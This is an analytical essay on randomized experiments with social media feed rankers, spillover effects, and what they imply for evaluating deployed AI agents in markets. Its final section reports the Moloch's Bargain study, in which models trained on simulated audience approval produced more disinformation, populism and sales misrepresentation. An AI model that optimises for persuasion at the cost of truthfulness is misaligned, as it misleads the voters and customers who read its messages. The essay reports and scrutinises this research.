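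About half of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler toward their own party rather than warmer toward the other. General trust in other people rose slightly. Well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence and beliefs about the other party's support for it did not change significantly.

Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes, and the more outcomes a study tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. A strict correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005. The unwelcome decline in reported experience meets this threshold, with a p-value of about 0.002, but the fall in polarization, at about 0.02, does not. One could argue for a more lenient threshold for polarization, because four of the five rankers aimed to reduce it and all five estimates are in the same direction.

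The five estimates for polarization also differ by no more than chance would produce. The experiment therefore cannot show which ranker works best, or whether demoting toxic posts as well as promoting constructive ones works better than only promoting constructive ones.

The effect on polarization was also measured after less than six months of exposure, although the study is described as lasting that long. It combines surveys from the week before the November election and from January. By the first survey, three of the rankers had been running for about four weeks on X and Reddit and for only one or two weeks on Facebook. By January, participants had had the new rankings for only three to four months. Stray and colleagues think this is long enough for users to adjust, since companies find that people usually adapt to a new ranking within about three months.

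### Side effects of the new rankers

*Add News* had the widest mismatch between purpose and result. Its designers wanted to make people better informed. In each survey, participants judged whether five recent headlines, some of which the researchers had altered, were true. People with *Add News* scored an estimated 0.089 SD lower than the control group (95% interval: −0.22 to 0.04 SD). The loss may be due to chance, but a substantial gain is unlikely.

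The same ranker had the largest estimated effect on polarization, a fall of 0.044 SD. Someone who judged it only by its own target would have discarded it. An earlier experiment cited by Stray and colleagues gave some reason to expect this effect, because people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became less polarized, by 0.03 SD. Five headlines are a crude test of knowledge, however, and these came from the day's top stories, which many people would have heard about anyway.

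The effect on knowledge may have differed by party affiliation. With all five rankers combined, knowledge fell by 0.15 SD among people who were not Democrats but did not change significantly among Democrats. This is one of many subgroup comparisons, so it needs confirmation.

*Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* also account for most of the decline in reported experience. For each platform, the survey asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen content that was bad for the world. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that posts contradicting people's beliefs can be unpleasant. They add that the two rankers may have removed posts people valued. That could be true of *Challenging Stereotypes*, but *Add News* removed no posts, although it pushed some further down.

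*Diverse Approval* is the purest example of bridging because it selects posts by predicted approval from both sides. A language model predicted how each party's average supporter would rate a post. The post needed at least 3 out of 5 on both ratings, and its score was the lower of the two. This ranker had the smallest estimated effect on polarization, 0.011 SD, and it reduced time on X by half a minute a day. The experiment is a weak test of the idea of bridging because the researchers had not systematically validated the model's ratings, so the posts may not have had the bipartisan appeal that it predicted.

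The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had different effects on time spent on different platforms. It used the same weights everywhere, but it increased daily use of X by 0.48 minutes and reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes.

X's own ranking was not maximizing the time these people spent there on their computers, since reranking increased it. Stray and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume that the interests of society and business conflict on every platform.

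The combined figures for time deserve some caution because they are almost identical to those for the two *Uprank Bridging* rankers alone. A simple average of all five rankers gives smaller effects of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, 0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The statistical model may give more weight to the two rankers that started earliest, or one of the published tables may contain an error. Either way, the effect on each platform has the same direction.

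### People who left the experiment

Most people who joined the study of three platforms did not finish it. About 17,100 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 of these (40%) answered the January survey.

The people who left in the first week do not bias the comparison between rankers, because everyone saw the platforms' normal rankings for at least two weeks after signing up. Their departure does limit the population to which the results apply. The participants were people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer and were willing to keep a researcher's extension on it for months for a small payment.

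Later losses of participants are more worrying, because people can leave the treated and control groups at equal rates but for different reasons. Stray and colleagues found that the groups answered the follow-up surveys at almost the same rate, with differences of about two percentage points at most, and that the chance of answering depended on party, education, initial polarization and similar traits in the same way in the treated and control groups. But if a ranker made 5% of its users more polarized by half an SD, and all of them stopped answering, the survey would miss an increase of 0.025 SD in the group's average, almost as large as the reported fall of 0.027 SD.

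There is no evidence that this happened, and the same problem could have hidden a benefit. But the estimate of such a small effect depends on assumptions about missing people that nobody can fully check. Gauthier and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem. Of the people who had to switch feeds, 22.7% dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who did not have to switch. They calculated bounds on the bias this could cause and concluded that it did not explain their results, which were also several times larger.

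### Perceived hostility on Bluesky

People form opinions of their opponents partly from what they think everyone else believes. William Brady, a management researcher at Northwestern University, and his co-authors studied these perceptions on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the eight-week experiment, which covered 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and ran around the 2024 presidential election.

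Brady's team randomly assigned each participant to one of three feeds. One showed the newest posts first, and another ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the large platforms do. The third, designed to limit the influence of extreme users, demoted accounts that post very often and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive posts more likely.

Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives the increase in political posts after the election as 57.3%, so the 80% figure probably applies to outrage. Brady's team used the same engagement ranker throughout, but its effect on content roughly doubled when the political climate changed, so an audit before the election would have underestimated its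 effect afterwards.

Participants with the engagement ranking came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. Kellogg Insight adds that they overestimated this hostility. Neither university account reports how participants' own feelings toward the other party changed.

The engagement ranking also made people worse at judging how their network felt about toxic posts, but the two accounts contradict each other on the direction of the error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, which would mean they thought their network was more tolerant than it was. Kellogg Insight reports that they thought it was less tolerant than it was.

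Kellogg's version is more plausible, because both accounts call the result unexpected and Brady had earlier theorized that charged content makes people think others are more accepting of extreme views. He suggests that toxic posts often start fights, which readers take as a sign of disapproval.

Despite these changes in perception, participants' posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Hardly anyone engaged with toxic or highly charged posts in any feed, so a change in that behaviour would have been hard to detect. Bluesky's users also lean left, and two months may be too short for new habits to form.

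The third feed reduced toxic content and outrage compared with the engagement ranking, and made people's judgments of what others find acceptable more accurate. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement ranking did. According to Northwestern's description, the feed demoted toxic posts directly, so the fall in toxic content mainly shows that this component worked, although Kellogg Insight presents the fall as a by-product of limiting extreme users. The improvement in people's judgments is more informative, because the ranker did not directly control them.

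### How well the targets predicted the outcomes

| Experiment | Design | Intervention | Outcomes that moved | Outcomes that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, seven weeks | Switching X's ranking on or off | When switched on: opinions on policy and news, engagement, accounts followed | When switched on: affective polarization, partisanship, well-being. When switched off: all of the survey outcomes |
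| Piccardi and colleagues | X users, ten days | Moving hostile posts up or down | Warmth toward the other party, emotions while using the feed | Emotions after the experiment |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, six months | Five new rankers | Affective polarization, general trust, reported experience (worse), time (up on X, down on Facebook and Reddit) | News knowledge, well-being, empathy, support for violence |
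| Brady and colleagues | 2,000 Bluesky users, eight weeks | Engagement ranking or a feed that limits extreme users, compared with newest first | Outrage and toxicity in the feed, perceived hostility, accuracy of perceived norms, enjoyment | Posting, liking and sharing |

The rankers' targets predicted some of these outcomes but not others. The engagement target did not predict the conservative shift on X, nor did the goal of spreading news knowledge predict the effects of *Add News*. Targets that concerned hostility itself were better predictors. Demoting hostile posts on X made people about 2 points warmer toward the other party, and the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points in the study of three platforms, which included a ranker with a similar aim. Stray and colleagues see this agreement as a sign that such results may be replicable.

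If more experiments confirm the pattern, they will weaken the claim that component scores cannot predict societal outcomes, at least for targets that closely resemble the outcome. There is still little evidence, and the null result on Facebook suggests that a forecaster would also need to know how much hostile content people already see.

The study of three platforms was not well suited to comparing the same ranker's effect on polarization across platforms, because many participants used more than one of them and each person has only one attitude toward the other party. Among participants who had not used X before the new rankings began, polarization fell by an estimated 0.015 standard deviations, but the margin of error is too wide to distinguish this from zero or from the overall result.

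## Why an experiment on individuals can miss the effect on a society

The five rankers that Stray and colleagues tested reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD among people whose friends still had the usual ranking and whose favourite authors were still writing to suit that ranking. Such an experiment estimates what happens when one person's feed changes and everyone else's stays the same. A platform that adopts a new ranker changes everyone's feed at once, and the effect could be larger, smaller or even opposite.

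### One person's feed or everyone's

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, defines these two effects for people who quit social media, and the definitions fit feeds equally well. Let Y(x, z) be a person's outcome, such as their hostility toward the other party. Here x is 1 if that person gets the new feed and 0 if not, while z is 1 if everyone else gets it and 0 if nobody else does. Averaged over the population,

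local effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

global effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The effect measured in an experiment on individuals equals the effect on a society if other people's feeds don't affect a person's outcome. Statisticians call it interference, or spillover, when they do.

Felton's example is Alice, a teenager who quits social media for a study while her friends keep using it. They show her posts on their phones. If social media makes them anxious, some of the anxiety may pass to her. They may also meet in person less than they used to, so she could end up lonelier than before she quit. And if bad news spreads best on social media, the newspapers Alice reads may print more of it. Felton compares her to the only person who quits smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers, though he says he does not mean that social media is as harmful as smoking.

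Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues point out in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) that someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through a ranking algorithm and reshared. When Facebook demoted like-minded sources for some users, it could only choose among posts by people whose own feeds were ranked as usual. They conclude that this interference between users biases even the estimates of effects on individuals toward zero.

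Whether this is a bias depends on which effect someone wants to estimate. Felton shows that people outside a study can influence all the participants even if the participants don't influence one another. Few of the 23,000 people in each Facebook experiment can have known each other, so the results are probably sound estimates of the local effect, but it is a mistake to read them as estimates of the global effect.

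### A worked example

Suppose that each person's hostility toward the other party, measured in SD, is

h = c + aT + bH

Here c is a constant, T is 1 if the person has the new feed and 0 if not, and H is the average hostility in the population. The number a is the direct effect of the feed, and b is the strength of people's response to the hostility around them. If a share p of the population has the new feed, averaging both sides gives H = c + ap + bH, so

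H = (c + ap)/(1 − b)

Two people in the same population face the same H, so a person with the new feed differs from one without it by a. But giving the feed to everyone raises p from 0 to 1 and changes the average by a/(1 − b).

The additional change comes in rounds. With a = −0.03 and b = 0.5, the new feed first makes everyone 0.03 SD less hostile. Being surrounded by less hostile people then lowers everyone's hostility by another 0.015 SD, then 0.0075 SD, and so on toward a total reduction of 0.06 SD. The rounds shrink as long as b is between −1 and 1. A negative b means people react against the mood around them, for instance by defending the other party when everyone else attacks it.

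| Response to others (b) | Difference between people with and without the new feed | Change in people without it when half the population has it | Change when everyone has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.03 | −0.135 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.03 | −0.015 | −0.06 |
| 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| −0.5 | −0.03 | +0.005 | −0.02 |

An ordinary experiment measures only the second column, which is the same in every row. If researchers change the feeds of 10,000 people in a country of 200 million, the control group moves by about 0.00001 SD even when *b* is 0.9. Recruiting more people would reduce the uncertainty in *a* but would not help them estimate *b*.

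Spillovers can be large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an American experiment on Facebook that let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. It produced about 60,000 additional votes directly and another 280,000 through its effect on users' friends. The total was 5.7 times the direct effect, which corresponds to a b of 0.82. But the message was designed to spread, since it showed people what others had done. A change in someone's feelings about a political party is much harder for friends to see, so b could be far lower for hostility.

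### Creators, history and averages

Besides interference between users, a trial's result may differ from the effect of a full launch because creators have no reason to adapt to a trial. Suppose an author has 10,000 readers, five of whom are participants, and the new ranker halves the exposure of her hostile posts. Those posts would lose 0.025% of their views during the trial, which she wouldn't notice. After a full launch, they would lose half. Clementson's main concern is this supply of messages, and Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to reduce polarization more if a platform adopts them, partly because of creators' incentives. They did not measure this, and in the theoretical models creators respond to a ranker in ways that can help or harm users.

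The effects of past exposure can also outlast a trial, as they may have done on X through the accounts people followed. Scientists call this hysteresis. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare overlooking it to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week, then concluding from their continued fluency that the app had taught them nothing. Felton gives the example of a 16-year-old who joined social media at 14. Critics want to compare her with someone who never joined, but a typical trial compares her with someone who also joined at 14 and has just taken three weeks off.

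Short trials can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial could make smoking look healthy. But effects do not always grow with time. Felton notes that people may get used to life without social media and return to their earlier mood.

Researchers also miss any effects on outcomes they don't measure. If the experiment that switched on X's ranking had measured only feelings toward the parties, it would have counted as another null result.

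An average can hide large effects on a few people. A mean change of 0.03 SD could come from everyone changing by 0.03 SD or from 3% of people changing by a full SD. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2026) reports that six weeks away from Instagram improved people's emotional state by 0.041 SD. An exploratory analysis in the paper suggests that the effect came from women under 25. If these women were a fifth of the sample and nobody else changed, they would have improved by about 0.2 SD. Subgroup checks can reveal such effects only if researchers can identify the susceptible people beforehand. Still, the 272 subgroup comparisons in the Facebook study of like-minded sources make a large effect on any obvious group less likely.

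### Eight copies of one market

Researchers can compare an outcome of a whole population only across several populations. Salganik, Dodds and Watts created such populations in the MusicLab study, published in 2006 as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, visited a site where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

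The site randomly sent some visitors to a version that did not show other people's choices. It sent the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads and ran independently of the others. The researchers ran the study twice with different people. In one run the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the other in a list with the most downloaded at the top.

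Popularity was more unequal in the eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and different songs won in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when listeners saw the ranked list. Quality still mattered, since the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well. The songs in between could finish almost anywhere. Watts later described a song that independent listeners placed 26th of 48, which came first in one world and 40th in another.

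An experiment within one world could have hidden the download counts from a random tenth of visitors. This would have shown how much the counts influence an individual listener, but not that a different song might have won. Studying that requires comparing whole worlds, so the sample size is eight, the number of worlds, no matter how many people visit each one.

Because worlds with identical rules ended up different, comparisons between countries or platforms need care. If one country polarizes after a change in ranking and another country without the change does not, the difference could be due to the same kind of chance. Chance probably affects attitudes to political parties less than tastes in unknown songs, because people already hold those attitudes when the experiment begins.

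### Randomizing groups

In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as all the pupils of a school, to the same treatment. On a social network, they can divide users into clusters with many friendships within each cluster and few between clusters. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that companies have long used such methods to test product features, but that the academics who worked with platforms to study societal effects randomized individuals.

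The main cost is precision. Suppose a trial has 20,000 participants, 200 in each of 100 towns. If it randomizes individuals, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.03 SD. If it randomizes towns, each person adds less information, because people in the same town resemble one another. The effective sample size is the number of people divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people per town and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between towns. With ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 10.95. The 20,000 people are then worth about 1,800, and the interval widens to ±0.09 SD. This trial would almost certainly detect the change of 0.30 SD that b = 0.9 implies, but it would miss the change of 0.06 SD that b = 0.5 implies about three times in four. To catch the smaller change four times in five, researchers would need nearly 480 towns, or fewer if they also used participants' earlier answers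 to reduce the noise.

A recent trial in Indonesia used very small clusters. SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) reports a study that this polling firm ran with Princeton University in 30 provincial capitals. The researchers asked 399 people to give up social media for a month and another 701 to do so together with any willing adults in their household. A control group of 402 carried on as usual. The table shows how much each group improved relative to the control group, in points on 100-point scales. Bold marks effects significant at the 5% level in SMRC's regression analysis.

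| Outcome | Asked to quit alone | Asked to quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Anxiety | 2.1 | **2.6** |
| Depression | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Sleep quality | **2.5** | **3.9** |
| Overall well-being | 0.8 | **1.6** |

In one trial, overall well-being improved twice as much when the household was invited to join in. Felton considers this suggestive evidence that larger interventions have larger effects per person. Only about a third of the other household members complied, and the gap might have been wider if all of them had.

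However, SMRC does not report a direct statistical comparison of the two ways of quitting. The household group was also larger, so its effects could reach significance more easily. If well-being scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a person's two scores correlate at 0.6, the 0.8-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of about ±1.7 points. Depression improved more among those who quit alone. Money could also explain the difference in well-being, because every household member who took part received 400,000 to 600,000 rupiah, so these families earned more from the study.

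Researchers can also build the groups themselves. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities, where they discussed 20 political issues over four weeks. The researchers tested whether norms or incentives could get silent members to take part. Building the groups gives researchers control over everything a community sees, but six communities are a small sample for drawing conclusions about communities in general.

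At the other extreme, a platform could change its ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen cities or countries. Creators with a mainly local audience would then have a reason to adapt, which no smaller design gives them. But a platform operates in a limited number of countries, and posts cross borders. *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (2025) offers a partial alternative, treating one large experiment on a network as many overlapping local ones. Researchers can then estimate some average direct and spillover effects, but predicting the effect of treating everyone can require further assumptions about how people respond to one another.

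Researchers can sometimes study group-level changes that they did not cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention work that used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges to study mental health, and Felton suggests comparing schools before and after phone bans. He argues that if scale matters, such studies should find larger effects than comparable studies of individuals. The school comparison is imperfect because schools do not choose their phone policies at random and pupils can still use social media at home.

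### Leaving a platform alone or together

The deactivation trial before the 2020 election, which paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram, followed a smaller one. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had participants leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The participants became less polarized, knew less about the news and reported greater well-being. Many also used Facebook less after the trial ended.

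Leaving Facebook had weaker political effects in the 2020 trial than in the 2018 trial, according to *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). In 2018, it reduced polarization over policy issues by 0.10 SD and affective polarization by 0.06 SD, although the second figure was not statistically significant. In 2020, the estimate for affective polarization was half as large, and the researchers could rule out an effect on issue polarization of more than 0.04 SD.

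One explanation Allcott and colleagues suggest is that political information from other sources saturated the 2020 campaign. People who left Facebook still reported getting political information about 25 times a week, only one time fewer than the control group. If Facebook had influenced what television covered and what friends talked about, people who left would still have been exposed to that influence. Deactivation is a stronger treatment than a new feed, but it changes only one person at a time. Allcott and colleagues caution that removing many users at once could have broader effects.

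*Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a review of existing studies that concluded that giving up social media entirely makes people feel neither better nor worse.

Someone who quits a social media platform alone may lose more than someone whose peers quit too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured this difference among more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Using a procedure that rewards honest answers, they asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The averages fell to $40 and $36 if the other participating students at their university were also leaving.

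The researchers then asked users how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students, including themselves, deactivate their accounts. On average, users would pay $28 to have everyone leave TikTok and $10 for Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap because people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

The Instagram figures show why people stay in a trap. Suppose a world without Instagram is worth $0 to a typical student. Using it along with everyone else is then worth −$10 to her, since she would pay $10 for everyone, including herself, to be off it. Being the only one to leave is worth −$57, since she would need to be paid $47 to do that. She stays because −$10 is better than −$57. An experiment that removed only her would measure a $47 loss, even though removing everyone would leave her $10 better off.

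In the formula for hostility, treating everyone can change the size of an effect but not its sign, as long as b is below 1. The sign changes here because other people's use of Instagram itself causes a spillover that is larger than the direct effect and works in the opposite direction.

These amounts are students' valuations of a short break, and nobody had yet carried out the mass deactivation. Researchers told students it would go ahead if two-thirds of their university joined, and on average students put the chance of that at about 45% for Instagram. Students gave positive values when asked the same questions about map apps, so the question format does not explain the result. Bursztyn and colleagues' 2025 version shows the same pattern: users value the platforms positively when others stay and negatively when spillovers are included. None of this concerns ranking or political attitudes,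 but it is good evidence that individual and collective effects can have opposite signs.

### Can interference explain away any null result?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that nobody has measured b for political hostility, and that the possibility of a large spillover is not evidence that one exists. If critics of social media cite every trial that finds an effect, and blame interference, short duration or past exposure whenever a trial finds none, no result can count against their claim.

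The direction of the error is also uncertain. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that these problems generally make trials understate effects, but they accept that trials can also overstate them, and that negative feedback can shrink or reverse an effect. In the worked example, with b = −0.5, the local effect is one and a half times the global one.

A very large b should also have noticeable effects outside social media. Turning a direct effect of 0.03 SD into a national change of 0.5 SD takes a b of 0.94, which multiplies every direct effect by 17, including those of scandals, wars and recessions. An event that directly made each person 0.03 SD more hostile would raise the national average by 0.5 SD, whereas Allcott and colleagues cite an average rise in affective polarization of only 0.021 SD a year since 1978. This argument is weaker if people influence one another slowly, because the changes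 would then be spread over many years.

Null results are therefore still informative. If the direct effect a is zero, the global effect a/(1 − b) is also zero, whatever b is. If the direct effect is between −0.03 and 0.03 SD and b is 0.5, the global effect is within 0.06 SD of zero. This limit does not cover creators' responses, because after a full launch creators could fill feeds with posts that nobody saw during the trial. The sceptic can also point to countries that adopted social media but did not see polarization rise as it did in America. Spillovers and creators' responses are already part of that outcome, although those countries also differ from America in other ways.

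Felton argues that small effects in trials are little evidence against the view that social media has harmed teenagers' mental health, but he does not treat them as evidence for that view. Not knowing b should make people less certain about the global effect in both directions.

Someone who believes in large spillovers could answer the sceptic by naming a mechanism and an expected size before seeing the data, and then testing them. For example, researchers could randomly choose 50 of 100 towns, give the new feed to a random half of the participating users there, and survey the other half, whose own feeds have not changed. This works only if the participants include most of the people who influence one another. If b is 0.9, the people with unchanged feeds should become 0.135 SD less hostile than people in the other 50 towns, and a trial with 200 participants per town would detect this about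 four times in five. If b is 0.5, the expected change is only 0.015 SD, which the trial would almost always miss. A null result would therefore be evidence against a tenfold spillover, but a modest one would remain possible.

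## What this implies for evaluating deployed AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts for its user, for example by buying goods, negotiating or setting prices. Developers test the model before release, but good scores do not reliably predict what will happen once millions of people use the agent, just as a recommender's component scores do not reliably predict its effect on a society. The model is only one part of the agent, and other members of the market or network respond to what the agent does.

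### The same model in different products

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write the behaviour of a deployed AI system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (its instructions, memory, tools and interface) and C is the context, including who uses the system and who supervises it. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, and the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently, but any test of the model alone gives both the same score. The scaffolding matters here in the way that the weights in a ranking formula do.

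Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders check whether each of 16 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measured eight properties that matter when people work with a system. None measured whether a system helps users check its answers, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users control how the model works. Vishwarupe and colleagues drew their list of properties mostly from research on human-computer interaction, and they accept that a list from another field would reveal other gaps.

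They also tested three models with four sets of instructions on 15 questions about medicine, law and technology, which produced 180 transcripts. One set told the model to help users verify its answer. Raters who did not know which instructions the model had received scored that help from 0 to 2. The table shows average scores for the 12 questions that left out important details.

| Model | No special instructions | Told to help users verify |
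|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Someone choosing a model by how it scores without special instructions would pick Llama, although Claude does far better when the instructions ask for verification. Each average is based on only 12 transcripts, and the differences for Llama could be due to chance.

These results also contradict Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposed rule that evidence from a simpler test sets an upper bound on how well a deployed system will do. Better instructions raised Claude's score from 0.42 to 2.00.

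Their argument proves that a model's test scores do not determine a system's behaviour, but the scores may still be informative. For GPT-4o, the score without special instructions exactly predicted the score with them. The test also covered only one assistant answering one user at a time. When many agents interact, each agent's context includes the other agents and changes whenever they do.

### Markets where agents buy and sell

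*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that researchers at Microsoft built, in which agents act for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looks for a restaurant that serves certain dishes and has certain amenities, such as outdoor seating. It searches, exchanges messages with the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one.

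A suitable order is worth twice its average price to the customer, and an unsuitable one is worth nothing. If an order costs $11 on average, getting it for $10 at a suitable restaurant gives a net benefit of $12. Paying $9 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted gives a net benefit of −$9.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

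In a test with three identical businesses, the agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors.

A test of a single agent could have found this bias, but only if the tester had thought to vary the order in which offers arrive. The better models had no clear preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so they would have passed the more obvious test.

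Testing a buying agent cannot show how sellers will respond to it. Bansal and colleagues expect businesses to invest in answering quickly instead of improving what they sell, but the businesses in the market they studied could not adapt, so this remains a prediction.

Sellers' response may also depend on how many customers use agents. Suppose three equally good sellers share a market, agents buy from the fastest seller 80% of the time, and people without agents choose evenly. A seller that becomes the fastest gains 47 percentage points of market share if everyone uses an agent, but only 2.3 points if 5% of customers do. If a faster system costs as much as a seller earns from 10 points of market share, it is profitable only if more than 21% of customers have agents. In a trial that gave agents to 5% of customers, sellers would therefore not change.

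Markets of agents can also differ from markets of people in ways that don't show up in any single agent. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets of AI agents, in which experts know more than their customers, with an earlier experiment on people that used the same rules. About 50% to 60% of the human sellers took part, and trade seems to have been fairly evenly spread. Participation among agents was often close to 100%, but trade was much more concentrated on a few experts. Each agent's choice of expert may be sensible even when trade is concentrated, because concentration results from many agents' choices together.

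### A market with real goods

Evidence from real agent markets is scarce. The best-documented case is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week market in December 2025 for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent with a budget of $100 then negotiated for them without further instructions. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

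Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and people exchanged goods according to the results of one of them. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was the fairest, participants rated deals by the two models 4.05 and 4.06.

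Ordinary benchmarks would have predicted that the stronger model would get better prices, but they would have been a poor guide to the effect of giving it to everyone, because whatever a seller gains on the price, the buyer loses. Anthropic's estimates imply that moving both sides from Haiku to Opus would raise the average price by only about 23 cents (2.68 − 2.45). Each person has a good reason to upgrade, but once everyone has, hardly anyone gets better prices than before. Better agents could still create value by finding trades that weaker ones miss.

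The participants were volunteers who worked for the developer and traded with colleagues, so the market lacked the pressure of a commercial one. Four copies of the market are also a small sample for measuring anything that varies between markets.

### Models that train on an audience's reactions

Companies and campaigns may train their models on whatever wins customers or votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the consequences with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two statements for a political candidate or two posts about a news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people choosing between them, and the model trained on the version most of them preferred. In one variant, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

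The training worked. For example, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained version's posts. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content, and the table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training with comments.

| Type of harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
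| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but mostly by small amounts. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. Llama's rate fell on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures came from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

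El and Zou tested one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This supports the finding that training made the pitches more persuasive, but it does not show whether they misled anyone.

Tests of the original models would not have predicted these changes, because the training came later. El and Zou did find the changes when they repeated the same tests after training, so a developer could catch them by testing again after every round of training. The effect on a whole election would still be unclear. If two candidates trained their models this way and improved equally, neither would gain votes over the other, but both would spread more disinformation.

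### A shared bias among unbiased agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a memory of its last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a single letter, as did larger groups of up to 200.

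In one version, the copies could choose only Q or M. With no memory of earlier play, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, close enough to half that the difference could be chance. But by a copy's third interaction, the probability of picking M had risen to 56.3%, and groups tended to settle on M.

The bias came from how Llama reacted to its own history. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, a copy chose M 84.8% of the time. An unbiased copy would choose Q just as often if the letters in that history were swapped, but Llama chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

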